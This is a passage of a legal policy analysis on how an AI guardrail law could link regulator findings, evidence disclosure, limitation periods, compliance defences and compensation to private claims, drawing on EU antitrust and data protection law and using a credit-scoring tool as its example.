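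In June 2026, the court suggested that an authority could pause a complaint until the judgment in a related lawsuit is final, and then take the judgment into account. The Austrian authority had rejected a doctor's complaint about a website that rates doctors because she was already suing the site. Fritz and Duschnig (2026), in *Parallel, not exclusive*, explain that an authority may not reject a complaint solely because a lawsuit is pending. If the lawsuit failed on a technicality after the deadline for complaints had passed, the doctor would have no remedy left. Austrian law has no clear procedure for pausing a complaint, so the authority will generally have to decide anyway and may contradict the court hearing the lawsuit. Ireland's regulator tells complainants that it may have to suspend a complaint that would interfere with a court case, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Parallel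 remedies under the GDPR*.

Parallel routes also suit guardrails better than requiring people to complain to the regulator first. An AI regulator will decline many complaints, so that requirement would often only delay people's claims. The statute should explicitly allow the regulator to pause an individual complaint while a related lawsuit proceeds. It should not extend that power to investigations of the whole system, because an order to stop a dangerous tool should not have to wait for one person's lawsuit.

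### Whether the regulator's finding binds the court

In a follow-on claim, someone seeks compensation for a breach that a regulator has already found. The court could decide afresh whether there was a breach, treat the regulator's finding as binding, or treat it as prima facie evidence, which stands unless the company disproves it.

EU competition law uses the second and third options. Under Article 9 of the Antitrust Damages Directive (Official Journal of the European Union, 2014), courts must treat a breach as proven once their own national authority's decision on it is final. Courts elsewhere in the EU must accept the decision as at least prima facie evidence. Decisions by the European Commission bind courts in every member state.

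Once a regulator has proved a secret cartel, claimants do not have to prove it again. Wurmnest and Gömann (2022), in *Comparing Private Enforcement of EU Competition and Data Protection Law*, cite a study that counted around 650 damages claims in German courts in 2019, though some of those may not have followed a regulator's decision.

A binding finding still leaves the claimant a lot to prove. The Commission fined the hotel company Meliá over contracts that treated customers differently depending on where they lived or came from. When a Portuguese consumer association prepared a claim, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the decision established the breach but not the harm or the causal link between them, according to the court's case-law summary, *Actions for damages for infringements of the competition law provisions* (2026). The directive does presume that cartels cause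 harm, because they usually raise prices. Wurmnest and Gömann doubt that a similar presumption would suit data protection, where breaches vary too much to have a typical result; guardrail breaches vary just as much.

A regulator's decision can take years to become final. Spain's competition authority ruled against Nissan and other companies in 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision against Nissan only in 2021. When a car buyer sued in March 2023, Nissan argued that the claim was too late. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the limitation period, the time allowed for suing, could not start until the decision was final and the public could read the judgment upholding it.

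The directive gives claimants at least five years to sue. It also requires countries to pause or restart that period when an authority investigates, and a pause must last until at least a year after the authority's decision becomes final. Without these rules, claimants would have to sue before the regulator had finished collecting the evidence they need.

An AI law could copy all of this, although in Australia it would be safer to make a regulator's finding prima facie evidence than to make it binding. The Australian constitution reserves federal judicial power for the courts, so a law that made the finding binding would invite a constitutional challenge. Australian competition law already treats findings that courts make in the regulator's cases as prima facie evidence. Regulators should also consider follow-on claimants when they accept a binding commitment, because a case that closes without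 a finding leaves claimants without one to rely on. Requiring the company to agree to a published statement of facts would partly solve this.

### What claimants can see of the regulator's file

The regulator's file may contain the evidence a claimant lacks. The Antitrust Damages Directive sorts this evidence into three groups, which the table applies to the credit-scoring tool.

| Document in the file | When a court can order its disclosure |
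|---|---|
| Test reports, loan files and emails that existed independently of the investigation | At any time |
| The company's written answers to the regulator, and the regulator's preliminary findings | After the regulator closes its case |
| A voluntary confession in return for a lower fine, or an admission made to settle the case | Never |

The claimant must first show that the claim is plausible. In the Meliá case, this required less than showing that the claim was more likely true than not. Claimants cannot ask for the whole file, and courts should turn to the regulator only if nobody else can reasonably supply the document. To protect trade secrets, a judge can black out passages, hold a closed hearing or limit who sees the evidence.

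The AI Act's rules do much less for claimants. Under Article 8(10) of the European Commission's 2026 implementing regulation, a developer that obtains documents from the Commission's file while defending itself may use them only in that case or in related proceedings about the AI Act. It could not, for instance, use a customer's confidential evidence against that customer in a contract dispute. The regulation gives people harmed by a model no access to the file, so they would have to rely on other disclosure rules.

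There is a good reason to keep some of the file closed. A company that confesses would otherwise hand claimants a written admission, while one that stays silent would not. Confessing makes financial sense only if

reduction in the fine > increase in expected damages

Suppose that the tool cost small businesses A$40 million in total. If access to the confession raised their chance of winning from 10% to 40%, the company's expected damages would rise by

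0.30 × A$40 million = A$12 million

Few regulators could offer a discount that large. If the confession stayed secret but claimants could still get the test records, their chance might rise only to 15%. The increase would then be A$2 million, and a modest discount would be enough. These figures are invented, but the directive reflects the same concern, and it also limits how much a company with full immunity owes to the customers of other cartel members.

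The protection should not cover everything a company sends the regulator. Companies have to file legally required incident reports, unlike voluntary confessions, even without protection. Claimants could receive these reports once the regulator closes its case.

### Whether compliance protects a company

When a company meets every guardrail and its system still harms someone, the law can treat compliance as a complete defence, as grounds for a presumption in the company's favour, or merely as evidence.

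Making compliance a defence to private claims gives companies the strongest reason to comply, since they know in advance what will protect them. Under Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act, for example, a business whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework has a defence against tort claims that inadequate security led to a data breach. But if the framework misses a danger, the victim bears the loss.

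A rebuttable presumption that compliant companies are not liable gives them some certainty but lets claimants challenge a poor standard. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the design met the mandatory federal safety standard for the relevant risk. The claimant can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. The second ground gives manufacturers a reason to be open with regulators, but proving that a federal standard is inadequate is expensive.

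Treating compliance only as evidence makes sense if the rules are a minimum and companies know more than the officials who wrote them. Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, a company that meets a federal safety rule can still be liable under state law, though a court can consider that it followed the rule. The GDPR is stricter, because a company that breaks it and causes harm must pay unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

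For most guardrails, compliance should count only as evidence, because if it were a complete defence, a developer could avoid liability by relying on its own certificate. A presumption in the company's favour would be reasonable if an auditor chosen by the regulator had checked for the specific problem, such as errors on small firms, and the company had disclosed everything it knew. Farthing and colleagues proposed reducing the liability of companies that comply, without specifying by how much, and this approach would be one way to do it.

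### Who pays, and how often

A regulator can also seek compensation on victims' behalf. Australia's consumer law lets the competition regulator ask a court for orders that compensate people who are not parties to the case. One case can compensate thousands of people who would never hire a lawyer, and those who accept the money generally cannot claim again for the same loss. The statute has to grant this power clearly. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could not obtain refunds for consumers under a provision it had used for decades.

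A fine punishes the breach and damages repair the loss, so a company can owe both without paying twice for the same thing. The company does pay twice if a regulator's order and a lawsuit both compensate the same person for the same loss. The simplest solution is for the court to deduct from the damages any compensation the claimant has already received. The Antitrust Damages Directive likewise rules out compensation above the actual loss, including punitive damages.

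Settlements need a more precise rule if two companies share the blame. Under Article 19 of the directive, a settlement reduces the claim by the settling company's share of the harm, regardless of how much it paid. For example, if the small business lost A$200,000, and the bank was responsible for 30% of this (A$60,000) but settled for A$40,000, the business could claim A$140,000 from the software company. It would lose the A$20,000 difference, which the software company does not have to cover.

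The directive also lets an authority reduce a fine if the company has already compensated victims through a settlement. This gives companies a reason to pay early, and as long as the reduction is no larger than the payment, the breach costs them no less in total. The regulator should count only money that has reached the victims, not promises or vouchers.

Australian consumer law requires the court to give preference to compensation over a fine if a company cannot afford both. An AI law should do the same, because a small developer may be unable to cover the losses even without a fine.

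### Claims by consumer organisations

Consumer organisations can sue over breaches of the AI Act through representative actions under the EU's Directive 2020/1828, as the European Commission's *Article 110* page shows. An organisation can get an order stopping a breach without proving that anyone lost money, which suits process duties well. Once the high-risk duties apply, it could seek an order against an untested tool that scores individual borrowers. It can also seek compensation, but it would have to base that claim on another law because the AI Act creates no right to compensation. The directive covers only consumers, so it would not help the small business.

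Data protection cases show that court orders are easier to get than damages. In 2022 the Court of Justice allowed consumer associations to sue Meta without a mandate from the people affected, according to KPMG Law's *ECJ* (2022). A collective claim for damages has to combine many people's losses in one case. Germany introduced such claims in 2023 for consumers who opt in, according to Hengeler Mueller's *Federal Court Decision on Scraping Increases GDPR-related Litigation Risks*. But Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* reports that a German court recently rejected a Dutch organisation's claim against the platform X because the users' non-material harms were not similar enough to combine. The ruling can be appealed.

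Borrowers who were refused loans could face the same objection, since their finances and losses differ. People who never received a required notice about AI have more in common. A regulator's finding can make either kind of case easier, because Directive 2020/1828 lets the parties use an authority's final decision as evidence in a compensation claim against the same company for the same practice.

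### The bank example in both directions

Suppose a guardrail law protects small companies, lets them sue for their losses, and copies the antitrust rules on findings, evidence and time limits. The dates below are invented.

| Months after the refusal | What happens | Effect on the small business's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The bank refuses the credit | The business has a loss but does not know about the missing test |
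| 6 | The regulator starts investigating both companies | The limitation period is on hold |
| 18 | The regulator finds that the software company skipped the test and the bank failed to monitor the tool; both appeal | The findings do not bind the court yet |
| 30 | The appeals fail, and the final decision becomes public | The court must accept both breaches |
| 33 | The business sues and requests the test records and the regulator's analysis | The court can order disclosure because the regulator's case is closed |
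| 42 | The pause ends | The business would have had five more years to sue |
| 48 | The court decides on harm and compensation | The business receives its loss, minus anything already paid |

An ordinary three-year limit starting at the refusal would have left the business only six months to sue after the appeals. With the regulator's analysis, the business also doesn't have to test the tool itself, but it still has to prove that it was creditworthy. If the court values the lost chance of credit at A$133,000 and the business has already received A$50,000 through a regulator's order, the court should award the remaining A$83,000.

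A lawsuit can also come first. The small business might sue the bank for failing to act as a prudent banker, and discover from the bank's documents that nobody had tested the tool on small firms. The bank may offer a generous settlement if the business keeps quiet, and customers of the other 11 banks that use the tool would not find out about the lack of testing. Even without a settlement, a party in Australia generally needs the court's permission to use documents obtained through disclosure for another purpose.

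The guardrail law should therefore let claimants pass such documents to the regulator, and void any settlement term that forbids it. It should also require claimants to send the regulator a copy of any claim that alleges a guardrail breach. EU competition law requires member states to send the Commission copies of judgments, but this rule misses cases that settle.

Once alerted, the regulator could support the business in court, as Hungarian law allows the data protection authority to do for claimants. It might let the court decide the dispute with the bank first, but it should demand the software company's records immediately, because that company is not a party to the lawsuit and a judgment against the bank would not bind it. If the regulator makes its own finding about the missing test, customers refused by any of the 12 banks can use that finding in follow-on claims.
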